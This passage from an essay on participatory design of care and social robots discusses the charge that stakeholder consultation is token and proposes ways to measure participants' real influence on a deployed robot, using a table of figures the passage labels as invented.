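A company can keep a robot available, but it can also remove a feature that participants wanted if the feature is expensive. The Naver researchers point out that designers may be unable to intervene once someone else owns the technology. Publication makes the knowledge public but does not make anyone responsible for a working robot. A care home could protect itself by agreeing in advance who will repair the robot and who must consult residents before changing it. Teaching a robot on site, as in *LEADOR*, partly helps because people can keep correcting its behaviour after the design phase, as long as someone maintains it.

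### Participation as decoration

Some critics would argue that, beyond these practical difficulties, participation can harm the people consulted. Suppose a care home signs a contract for a robot because it wants fewer night staff, then invites residents to a workshop where they choose a voice and a name. The home's brochure says that residents co-designed the robot. The workshop changed nothing that the home cared about, but it made the decision harder to oppose, because anyone who complains now seems to be disagreeing with the residents. On this argument, the residents would have been better off without the workshop, since it took up their afternoon and gave the home their endorsement.

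The problem in this example is that the home made the important decisions before the workshop and kept the right to ignore the advice. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. The staff who run the workshop may sincerely want to help and faithfully record every comment.

Several findings support the charge that participation is token. Some of the German project teams valued user involvement because it gave their work credibility and could help market the system. The union representatives at Örebro had seats but little influence. In the projects Winkler and Spiekermann reviewed, researchers rather than stakeholders usually supplied the expertise for technical investigations. If that is typical, participants normally advise rather than decide. But these reviews counted the steps researchers carried out, and someone can have a vote without doing technical work, so the figures don't show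 how often participation is token.

Defenders can reply that stakeholders' advice often influences a design even when they have no formal say in decisions. The gym instructor had no reported formal power over the engineers, but they added his cool-down walk because it was a good idea. The farm study suggests that consultation can also change how engineers think, which may improve robots they build later. Wanting credibility is weak evidence of bad faith, since a team that had followed its users' wishes would also want to publicize that. The German projects that hoped for credibility also expected users to become equal partners in the research.

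A workshop should not have the final say on some matters, such as the safety limits that protect visitors. But if designers consulted nobody, they would probably return to the narrow concern with collisions that Cheon and Su found among roboticists.

These replies defend consultation, but they do not justify calling it co-design. If engineers accept only the advice they like, participants have no protection when their interests conflict with the organisation's. The charge is therefore most convincing where an organisation had something to lose, such as the savings on night staff. To answer it, an organisation can state before the workshop which decisions are still open, and whether these include buying a robot at all. Residents can then decide whether to take part if, for example, they can choose only the robot's voice and name. After the workshop, the organisation can publish the requests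 it refused and its reasons.

### How to measure influence

A more convincing test would follow each request from the workshop to the robot in daily use. The table gives invented figures for a project in which residents and staff made 40 specific requests.

| Where an assessor looks for the requests | Number found | Share kept since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Recording of the workshop | 40 | |
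| The team's written summary | 34 | 85% |
| Testable requirements | 17 | 50% |
| The robot at the end of the project | 13 | 76% |
| The robot in daily use a year later | 6 | 46% |

Only 15% of the requests remained after a year, and the table shows where the others were dropped. Translating requests into requirements more effectively would help, but not enough. If all 34 requests in the summary became requirements and the later losses stayed in proportion, 12 would remain after a year. This project also needs someone to look after the robot when the funding ends.

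The assessor should also calculate the share of the deployed robot's requirements that trace back to a participant. If the robot has 200 requirements, the six surviving requests account for 3%. A low share isn't necessarily a failure, because many requirements concern batteries and wiring. It would be fairer to count only those that affect how the robot treats people. An IEEE 7000 register could supply much of this information if the team also recorded who made each request. The assessor would still have to test the robot, since a requirement can remain in a document when the robot no longer meets it.

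Tracing a requirement to a participant does not prove that the participant caused it, because the team may have already planned it. The team should write down what it plans to build before it consults anyone. Suppose 25 of the 40 requests match the plan and 15 contradict it. If five of the six surviving requests were already in the plan, the participants changed the team's mind in only one of 15 disagreements. The share of disagreements in which the team adopts the participants' request is probably the best measure of their influence, because agreeing to something already planned requires no change from the team.

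Plans also change for other reasons, such as a new sensor or a smaller budget. To separate the effect of consultation from these, a team could list 20 undecided features, record its provisional choice for each, and pick ten at random to discuss with participants. If it later changes six of those ten and two of the others, consultation probably accounts for some of the difference. However, if consultation had no effect, at least six of the eight changes would still fall in the discussed group about 8% of the time, so several projects would have to pool their results for stronger evidence. The comparison may also understate the effect, because discussing some features with participants may change how engineers think about the others.

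The assessor should come from outside the design team and ask participants whether the robot does what they meant. For example, a resident's request for privacy may lead only to a small recording light that she cannot see from her bed.

More stakeholder influence is not always better. If hearing residents persuade a team to drop flashing alarms, measured influence goes up but deaf residents are less safe. An assessor should therefore report whose requests made it into the finished robot, as well as how many. When asking how the robot behaves, the assessor should also include people who never attended a workshop, such as the cleaner and the night nurse.
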